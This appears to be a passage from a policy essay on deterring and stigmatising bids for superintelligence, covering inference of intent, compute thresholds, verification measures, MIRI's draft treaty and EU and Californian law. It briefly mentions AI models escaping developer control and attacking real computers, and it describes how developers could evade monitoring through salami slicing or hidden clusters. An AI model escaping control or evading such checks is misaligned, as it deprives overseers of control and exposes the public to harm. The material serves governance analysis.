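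Knobe's result also complicates the formula S × d × a × i, which treats the strength of disapproval (S) and the chance of proving intent (i) as separate. The chairman had the same motive in both stories, yet people saw intent far more often when the outcome was bad. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, call this reasoning from outcomes to minds "backwards inference". If onlookers judge AI developers in this way, stronger disapproval of superintelligence would by itself make them more likely to see a project as a bid for it. This supports the view that shared disapproval matters more than clear facts. It could also divide governments, because one that expected to benefit from a project might see a product where another saw a bid for superintelligence, and more evidence might not resolve the disagreement.

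### Reading purpose from conduct

Nobody can observe a motive, so accusers have to infer it from what a developer or government does. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use such evidence to question whether the United States and China are racing to superintelligence at all. They see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. China, at least in public, does not clearly talk or act as if it wants to get there first. The American government has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if it expected AI to decide who dominates the world.

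The same method can support the opposite conclusion. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote President Trump's statement that "whoever wins AI, wins", and in November the US government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese laboratories. Governments seldom act with a single purpose, so an accuser can usually find conduct that fits the charge. A wrong inference may also come true. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the belief that it is already racing spreads.

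Defensive measures are especially ambiguous. Hendrycks and Khoja count protection against sabotage as a sign of hostile intent when a state also rejects inspection. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, however, the political scientist Karl Mueller describes both protection and concealment as ordinary ways to discourage an attack. He advises leading AI powers to reduce weaknesses that might tempt a rival to strike, and notes that many such measures threaten nobody. A state that followed his advice could appear hostile to one that reasoned like Hendrycks and Khoja. The kind of protection might help distinguish hostile intent from ordinary caution, since very few companies need to put a data center under a mountain, while all of them need to protect their networks from thieves.

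People also tend to infer too much about others' views from their conduct. In another experiment that Klein and colleagues repeated, 7,197 participants read an essay for or against the death penalty and learned that the writer had been assigned that side. They then guessed the writer's real opinion on a scale from 1 (against) to 15 (in favour). Their average guess was 11.0 if the essay supported the death penalty and 4.5 if it opposed it. Onlookers might similarly treat a company's secrecy as a sign of its ambitions even when a government had ordered it or a customer's contract required it.

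How much a suspicious act reveals depends on how often innocent developers do the same thing. Suppose that 5% of large training runs are strategic bids for superintelligence, and that secrecy marks 80% of bids and 20% of commercial runs. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 are bids, of which 40 are secret. The other 950 are commercial, of which 190 are secret. The chance that a secret run is a bid is therefore

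40 / (40 + 190) ≈ 17%

Secrecy more than triples the probability that a run is a bid for dominance, but five out of six secret runs are still innocent. Refusing a voluntary inspection might be no more revealing than secrecy, because many ordinary companies would also refuse, to protect their methods. If every developer had a duty to accept inspection, far fewer innocent ones would refuse. The table uses invented figures for all three signs.

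| Sign | Share of bids that show it | Share of commercial runs that show it | Chance that a run showing it is a bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 80% | 20% | 17% |
| Refusing a voluntary inspection | 80% | 50% | 8% |
| Refusing an inspection that is a duty | 80% | 2% | 68% |

Bidders behave the same way in all three rows. The last sign is much stronger only because few innocent developers show it. Accepting inspection also becomes more reassuring, since a developer that accepts a compulsory inspection has only about a 1% chance of being a bidder, down from 5%.

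These results depend heavily on the share of large runs assumed to be bids for dominance, and nobody knows the true share. If it were only 1%, refusing a compulsory inspection would raise the chance of a bid from 1% to 29%, so most developers who refused would not be making one. Bidders could also learn to let inspectors in and hide their plans. If only 20% of bidders refused, refusal would raise the chance from 5% to about 34%.

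Governments that wanted to be 80% sure of a bid would not act even at 68%. But if there is a duty to accept inspection, they have a simpler charge to make, because refusing inspection is itself a violation. Iran, for example, said that it was enriching uranium for peaceful purposes. In September 2005 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, partly by failing to report nuclear material and activities, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions in December 2006. Neither body had to prove that Iran wanted a bomb. Vaynman and Volpe also argue that Iran's earlier promises of transparency made its programme harder to hide.

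### Rules about purpose and rules about acts

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, makes purpose part of the violation. It defines any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack. Negotiators could not simply ban the substances, because some also have civilian uses. Armies used chlorine and phosgene as poison gas in the First World War, but water companies now disinfect with chlorine and factories make plastics from phosgene. Thiodiglycol can be used to make both mustard gas and ballpoint pen ink.

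A rule about purpose is hard to evade by inventing something new. When attackers poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, in 2018, they used a nerve agent that was not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. It still counted as a chemical weapon because its purpose was to poison people. Governments added that family of agents to the lists the following year.

The convention requires the types and quantities of chemicals to be consistent with the permitted purpose, so an owner's stated intent is not enough. If a country's pen factories need 100 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year and it buys 5,000 tonnes, it has to explain the excess. AI has no comparable test, because commercial demand for computing is so large that almost any amount is consistent with an ordinary business. A chlorine attack also shows that the chlorine was meant as a weapon, whereas by the time a developer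 used superintelligence against its rivals, it might be too late to punish anyone.

If a treaty set a compute threshold for training runs, a company that exceeded it would be in violation whether it was building a commercial product or seeking world dominance. Investigators would need to establish how much computation took place and who was responsible, but not why. However, the rule would also cover harmless projects, and people may see little disgrace in breaking it. A developer that slightly exceeded the limit to improve a translation program might be fined but would probably keep its customers.

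Breaking a numerical limit can still become stigmatized. Since 1967, it has been an offence in Britain to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood. The figure is somewhat arbitrary, and a driver's reason for travelling is normally no defence. Many people at first saw getting caught as bad luck, but drink-driving is now shameful after decades of campaigns about the people killed by drunk drivers. Exceeding a compute threshold might become similarly stigmatized if people came to associate it with danger, but campaigners would have to create that association without a yearly count of victims.

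### A red line at automated AI research

A ban on fully automated AI research would also prohibit an act, but that act is more closely connected to the danger than the size of a training run is. Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human researchers, which he considers the most credible path to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from current practice, in which AI assists human researchers. A company that broke the ban could not defend itself by saying it only wanted a better product.

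Abecassis thinks this line would be hard to enforce. He argues that a threat can deter an act only if nobody can commit the act without crossing the line, others can detect the crossing, and everyone understands where the line is. Automation doesn't meet the last condition because each new model does only a little more of the research than the one before. A developer can therefore use "salami slicing", taking many steps that are each too small to justify a response.

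Google DeepMind's recent statements show how hard it is to tell a commercial product from a bid for dominance. In October 2026 the company reported that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the company, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

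Both statements may be true. If each advance is harder than the last, a laboratory can benefit greatly from AI's help and still progress at a steady rate. But a government could quote the November interview to condemn Google or the October report to defend it. Even if about 12% of code changes need no human contribution today, it is unclear whether the violation would begin at 50%, 90% or 100%. If the line were full automation, a company could keep a few employees to approve the AI's proposals and claim that it had never crossed it.

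Abecassis also objects that the line comes too late. The same system that writes commercial software on its own might soon be able to produce a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal, leaving other countries little time to notice and respond. Moving the line back to the abilities that make automated research possible would not solve the problem, because AI abilities tend to improve together. A model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research, so a ban on AI research ability would also restrict ordinary programming ability.

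Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Frontier AI requires both, and outsiders can observe them more easily than research methods. He acknowledges that such a limit would delay other benefits of advanced AI. It would also require a large change in public attitudes, since many governments now compete to attract the data centers it would restrict.

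Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the months or years they expect between fully automated research and superintelligence would give rivals time to respond. If the line still proved too close to the danger, they say, inspections could help governments enforce earlier ones. They think deterrence can work with a rough line, which states could clarify through regular talks. If the talks failed, a first, limited act of sabotage would show a rival that it had gone too far. They accept that some terms, such as artificial general intelligence, are too vague to be useful. But they think exact rules have their own weakness, and describe tax law, which relies on them, as particularly fragile.

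Mueller agrees that an explicit line can make a threat more credible but also lets an opponent go right up to it safely. A government that doesn't know where the line is may stay further away. This is a good argument for ambiguity when one state is threatening another, but a weaker one for stigma, because governments that had never settled what "fully automated" meant would have to do so during a crisis, with the accused company's government taking part in the debate.

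Abecassis also points out that the plan's supporters expect the threat of sabotage to pressure rivals into accepting inspection, but without inspection a government may not know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states can begin with their own spies and add verification later. That may be enough for sabotage, but for stigma other governments would have to accept both the secret evidence and the accuser's interpretation of a line that nobody had defined.

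## What transparency would make stigma possible?

If developers had agreed in advance to open their data centers and records to inspectors, other governments would not have to trust an accuser's secret evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' work into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that the computing a developer declares matches what it did, and that no undeclared computing is taking place, either on spare capacity in a known data center or at a hidden site.

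Verification results can go to a few officials or to everyone. A confidential report may lead a regulator to fine the violator or one government to pressure another, but customers, voters and most states cannot condemn a violation they have never heard of. A measure can therefore work well as verification but contribute nothing to public stigma.

### Counting chips and checking their work

A chip registry would list each advanced AI chip with its serial number, owner and location. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers. Inspectors would visit each declared data center, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Governments could start these visits immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in.

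Chips might one day report their own location. A server in a known place would send the chip a random number, which the chip would sign with a secret key and return. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second and no signal is faster, so a reply within two thousandths of a second would put the chip at most 300 kilometres away. Anyone who extracted the key could have a different computer answer from somewhere else, and Scher and Thiergart think chips need better protection against this.

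A registry records where the chips are, but not what they compute. Inspectors could check this by accounting for chip-hours. The operator logs every job, and the inspectors re-run a random sample on computers that both sides trust. For a training run, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, and the inspectors repeat the computation between one copy and the next. If 1% of the logged stretches were false, inspectors who re-ran 300 of them would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The inspectors then compare the total logged work with what the chips could have done in that time.

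The share of a site's computing capacity that goes unexplained has to be very small. Suppose the operator of a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can account for 95% of a month's capacity. At the speed assumed earlier for training runs, the missing 5% comes to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, so two such months would be enough for a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Colossus 2 could perform that many operations in half an hour, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9% of its monthly capacity to rule out a secret run of that size there.

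Scher and Thiergart describe another approach, which makes large training runs impractical instead of detecting them. Inspectors would divide a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. A group that answers customers' questions sends and receives only text, which takes a few bytes per token. Groups that train a model together normally have to exchange corrections to all its parameters at every step. For a model of Llama 3.1's size, that is about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. At one gigabyte a second, each exchange would take 13.5 minutes, and a million steps would take about 26 years.

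These limits need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. But the limits depend on current training methods. If the groups exchanged corrections only once every 500 steps, the same transfers would take less than three weeks. Researchers have already trained smaller models this way.

Baker and colleagues also describe devices that operators could add to existing data centers. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips so a trusted computer could compare it with the declared job. Other sensors would measure physical signals such as power use. Security features inside the chips could reveal the most, but each government would have to trust the companies that designed and made them. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that developers could design and test one device, a tamper-proof processor mounted beside each chip, in less than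 two years. A year later, Baker and colleagues still found serious unsolved problems with every technical option and warned that a determined state could probably get around these options.

Closer inspection also gives inspectors more chances to steal. A finished model fits on a few hard drives, and a valuable training method may fit on a page. Arms inspectors have dealt with a similar problem. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors stood at the gates of a Soviet factory in Votkinsk and x-rayed rail cars big enough to hold a banned missile, but they did not enter the production halls. AI inspectors would need more access than that, because a model can leave a building through a cable or never leave at all. They could run the sensitive checks on a jointly guarded computer inside the building and take away only the result. But governments would first have to build such computers and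 convince each other that they were secure.

### People who know about the run

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Scher points to the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar programme for AI could offer rewards, anonymity, and asylum for informants and their families. Interviews with researchers are also possible now, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to question staff.

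Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how well such programmes work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 200 people knew about a secret training run and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be about 87%. With 20 people, it would be about 18%. A government could lower the chance of a report further by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families.

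An insider can supply evidence on all three conditions, since they may know that a run took place, who ordered it and what the managers hoped to gain. But Baker and colleagues have confidential channels in mind, which protect both the informant and the company's secrets. The public would hear of the violation only if whoever received the report announced it.

### Who ordered the run?

Written records could let inspectors establish who was responsible without waiting for an informant. For every large job, a data center could record the building's owner, the company operating the chips, the tenant and its parent company, and the manager who ordered the work. The tenant could also deposit a digital fingerprint of its code and data, a short string of characters that software calculates from those files. Any change to the files changes the string, but nobody can reconstruct the files from it.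 If the job later came under suspicion, inspectors could check whether the code the tenant showed them matched the fingerprint, and re-run a sample of the job to confirm that the tenant had used that code.

Blame would be harder to shift if a named official were responsible for each training run. Since 2002, the chief executives of companies listed in the United States have had to certify their accounts personally, and one who knowingly signs a false statement can go to prison. Scher suggests that five or more employees from different divisions of an AI company should regularly confirm that no prohibited research is under way. In the Zurich experiment, people who delegated a selfish decision escaped most of the punishment. If the person in charge had to sign, they could no longer delegate the decision and claim to know nothing about it. A company might still find a junior manager to sign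 and take the blame, so the rule should require the signature of whoever controls the run's budget.

Governments could publish the names of owners, operators and tenants at little risk to trade secrets, because the names reveal no training methods. Some tenants would object that competitors could learn how much computing they rent, so governments could publish only a rough size for each site alongside the names.

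### Declaring a purpose

Developers could also be required to declare, before a large run, what the model is for, who will use it, and whether it will do AI research. The declaration would be useful even though a developer planning a bid for superintelligence would describe a commercial product, because later conduct could contradict it. If a company declared that a model was a programming assistant, and its logs later showed the model spending most of its time designing a successor, critics could point to a false or outdated declaration instead of guessing at motives. Developers would have to update their declarations when their plans changed.

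Inspectors would have to monitor how the company used the model after training, which is harder than checking the training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the model inside a data center and watching that site closely. Inspectors who test what the model can do also need to know that it is the one in use and not a weaker substitute. Some chips have a protected area that runs only code both sides have approved, where inspectors could compare the fingerprints of the tested model and the one in use. But existing protections may not withstand an attack by a capable state, and tests of dangerous abilities are still unreliable.

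Baker and colleagues also mention a duty to accept inspection, which would make refusal a violation whatever the developer's purpose.

| Measure | Observability | Attribution | Intent | Ready to use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Shows where the chips are, but not what they compute | Names their owners | None | Yes for paper records, no for chips that report their location |
| Physical inspection | Confirms the number of chips and can find undeclared ones | Can confirm who operates the site | Little | Yes, with the host's consent |
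| Re-running logged jobs | Exposes false or missing entries | Ties the job to a tenant's code | Some, from the training data | No |
| Limits on connections between chips | Prevent large runs instead of revealing them | None | None | Nearly, but new training methods could defeat them |
| Whistleblower channels | Can reveal hidden sites and runs | Can name who gave the order | The most direct evidence | Yes |
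| Signed orders and tenant records | Little | Strong | Some | Yes |
| Declaration of purpose | Gives notice of declared runs | Names the developer | A claim that later conduct can contradict | Yes, though checking it is difficult |
| Duty to accept inspection | Makes a refusal visible | Identifies who refused | Removes the need to prove it | Needs a law or treaty |

The measures that are ready depend mostly on people and paperwork, and they provide more evidence about responsibility and purpose than most of the unfinished technology would. Better chips would mainly help confirm that the paperwork was complete.

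### MIRI's draft agreement

Training runs become more powerful by degrees, and no physical event marks the point at which one becomes a bid for superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted for MIRI by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is an attempt to create such a point by law. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep it in a registered and monitored facility. The hardware limit supports the training limit, because a cluster of 16 H100s, which would be exempt from monitoring, would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at the speed assumed earlier.

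MIRI first published the draft in November 2025. Its *Summary* (May 2026) and the version published in conference proceedings that July keep these limits. The *Summary* also sets a limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models. Without it, a developer could keep improving a powerful model that predates the agreement.

The ban would cover much of what AI companies now do. Llama 3.1 used 38 times as much computation as the draft allows, and MIRI notes that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. Companies could keep offering their existing models but could not train successors on that scale. The low limit leaves a margin for error, since nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model. It also means people would have to learn to condemn something that leading companies have done openly for years.

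The draft also creates many smaller duties with deadlines, and onlookers who could not judge a training method could easily tell whether a government had missed one. States would have to register their chip clusters within 120 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Before training a medium-sized model, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation, then wait for written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector on the site. A state questioned about its conduct would have to acknowledge the question within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.

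The draft presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission intends to create superintelligence, so a commercial purpose would be no defence. The public might still accept that excuse, especially from a hospital company that had trained a diagnostic model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft lets inspectors approve larger runs for medicine, self-driving cars and other safe uses, so the company's real offence would be failing to ask, which may not seem very shameful.

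The rule for approving inspections is the design's weakest part as a source of stigma. An executive council, made up at first of the United States and China, would have to agree unanimously to a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, so each country could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the stricter Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection requested by one state goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, though Scher notes that no state has ever used this right. If China blocked an inspection under MIRI's draft, the United States could still accuse it on the basis of American intelligence, but other countries would have to decide which to believe, as they did over Lop Nur.

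States outside the agreement would be harder to shame, since they could say they had broken no promise. India, Israel and Pakistan can say the same about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they never joined. The draft relies on denying such states AI chips, then on sanctions and, as a last resort, on sabotage or military attack. A member could leave with a year's notice, but would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first. A government that expected to build superintelligence within months might ignore the notice period, though doing so would at least be a public warning.

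Inspecting the largest sites would be cheap compared with building them. MIRI puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 of them would have cost roughly $3 billion. Twenty resident inspectors at $250,000 each would add $5 million a year, less than 0.2% of the price of the chips. For a university with 20 chips, a single inspector could cost a large fraction of what it paid for them, which is one reason to move small clusters into shared facilities. The main drawback is the progress that people would give up. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, along with losses for industry and investors, the end of the American lead, and the risk that governments would misuse the monitoring. They also accept that governments are not yet willing to adopt the agreement. MIRI suggests starting with domestic chip tracking and having Washington and Beijing notify each other before major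 training runs. The two governments would then know more about each other, but the public would learn nothing unless one of them published the notices.

### Research that needs few chips

Better training methods would soon weaken a fixed limit on training. If the computation needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, in line with past trends, a model that now takes 10²⁵ FLOP would need less than 10²⁴ in little more than two years. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could still control registered chips as the computation needed falls, but could not find every hidden cluster. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, more efficient chips, and ways to train a model across scattered sites.

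Since much of this research uses too few chips to be detected, Scher lists 28 other ways to check whether people are obeying such restrictions. Outside auditors could work full time in the offices of known AI companies, as inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Companies could register research plans in advance, and an AI system could read their code and report only suspected violations. Governments could use informants, search warrants or sting operations to find secret projects.

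Inspectors could detect some hidden research by testing the models it produced. If they knew a model's training computation and declared methods, and it performed much better than these could explain, its developer had probably used something undeclared. This evidence would arrive late, but several teams could test the model independently, so onlookers would not have to rely on one spy's report.

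The harder problem is deciding what counts as prohibited research. MIRI's draft restricts methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", among others. A researcher could always argue that an improvement was not significant or was meant for something else. The draft leaves less room for this argument by allowing medium-sized training runs to use only methods on an approved list. Using an unlisted method in one of these runs would then be a violation, however small the improvement. But the list would not cover smaller experiments.

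Checks on individuals would also cast suspicion on innocent people. Scher includes lie detectors among the options but notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening. A test that wrongly flagged 5% of 20,000 researchers would flag 1,000 innocent people. Inspectors could use such a test to choose whom to interview, but nobody should publish the results. Monitoring AI systems that do research raises fewer such objections, although copies of those systems are much easier to hide than people.

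### European and Californian rules

The European Commission has had some of these powers since 2 August 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and restrict their sale. It must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, so part of what developers report becomes public. The Act protects most of the rest as confidential.

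When the Commission first used these powers, the public learned which companies were under scrutiny and roughly why, but not what they replied. Its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered about the summer's break-ins were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, announced the requests at a summit in Dublin. They covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

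The legal dispute that Constantin reports depends largely on how far the Act's exemption for research extends. The exemption also covers testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies could say that they were running laboratory exercises, while the Commission could reply that the models had attacked real computers. The scope of the exemption matters even more for a bid for superintelligence, because a developer that kept its best model for internal use might argue that the model never reached the market. If that argument succeeded, the Commission would have less power over such models, which most need watching, than over models on the market.

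California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Most of the incidents it defines involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so the summer's break-ins may not have qualified. The law protects safety employees who report serious dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A fine of that size would matter little to a leading AI company, but a public lawsuit naming the company might do more damage.

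California's public records law exempts incident reports to the state. From 2027, the state will produce yearly summaries that leave out company names. Voters could learn from these that an AI model had escaped its developer's control, but not which company to attribute the escape to. Companies may report more honestly if they know that the state will not name them, which is a good reason for anonymity after minor accidents but a poor one after a deliberate violation.

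### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outsiders now have much closer access than these laws require. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff members would have access similar to employees'. The company compared them to resident bank examiners. METR can publish its reports without Anthropic's approval, though the company can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

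METR's evaluators at Anthropic are only partly like bank examiners. American examiners have legal authority over a bank, but they normally keep their findings confidential because bad news could start a run on deposits. METR works at Anthropic by agreement and has no power to punish it, but it can publish its findings. For stigma, the right to publish may matter more than legal authority. However, a company that planned a serious violation could keep the evaluators away from the project or refuse to renew the agreement.

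OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A few months' delay may be harmless for a report on office security, but if the report showed that a company had begun to automate its research, the public could learn of it too late to act.

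Readers of a redacted report also cannot tell whether a missing paragraph contained a trade secret or a violation. California already requires companies that redact their published safety documents to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as their security allows. Evaluators could also state whether the redactions changed their conclusions. Before they start, they could agree with the company that it may never redact three facts: whether they had the access they asked for, whether the company exceeded an agreed limit, and whether their access has ended.

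These arrangements cover companies that volunteered, and all the evaluators depend on those companies' cooperation. The evaluators also come from the same small field as the people they assess, which could make Chinese officials doubt a report that cleared an American company. A mixed team of American and Chinese inspectors, as in MIRI's draft, would be more credible abroad, but the companies would find it far harder to accept because they would fear espionage.

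### Who announces a violation?

The mission that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) set up in 2014 to investigate chemical attacks in Syria had good access to evidence, but for years it had authority to determine only whether someone had used chemical weapons, not who. A separate investigation with the United Nations could assign blame, and it held the Syrian government responsible for several attacks. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed that investigation's renewal in the Security Council, and it ended in 2017.

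In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify those responsible for chemical attacks. Its new team concluded in 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in the town of Ltamenah in 2017. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. The penalty was late and mild, but Russia could not block it because the members decided by majority vote.

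An AI inspectorate would need the same authority from the start. In MIRI's draft, details of model tests are secret by default, and the council does not have to announce that a member has broken the rules. But a state that attacks another's data center must publicly explain its reasons. The world might therefore first learn of a violation from a state's explanation for attacking the data center involved.

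The inspectorate could report on each registered site every three months without publishing all its evidence. It would name the owner and tenant, and state whether inspectors had full access and whether anyone had exceeded a limit. None of this would reveal how a company trains its models. The inspectorate should also state how large a violation its methods could have missed, so that governments could not present a lack of evidence as proof of innocence, as China did with the first statement about Lop Nur.

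A fixed schedule would also make it harder to hide a violation for political reasons. Keeping a violation secret can sometimes stop rivals from starting their own projects, but an inspectorate that chose case by case what to reveal would soon be unable to reassure anyone. If it had to report on every site, the public could infer from a missing entry that something was wrong. The reports would not cover hidden sites, so the public would still depend on an informant or a spy to learn that one existed.
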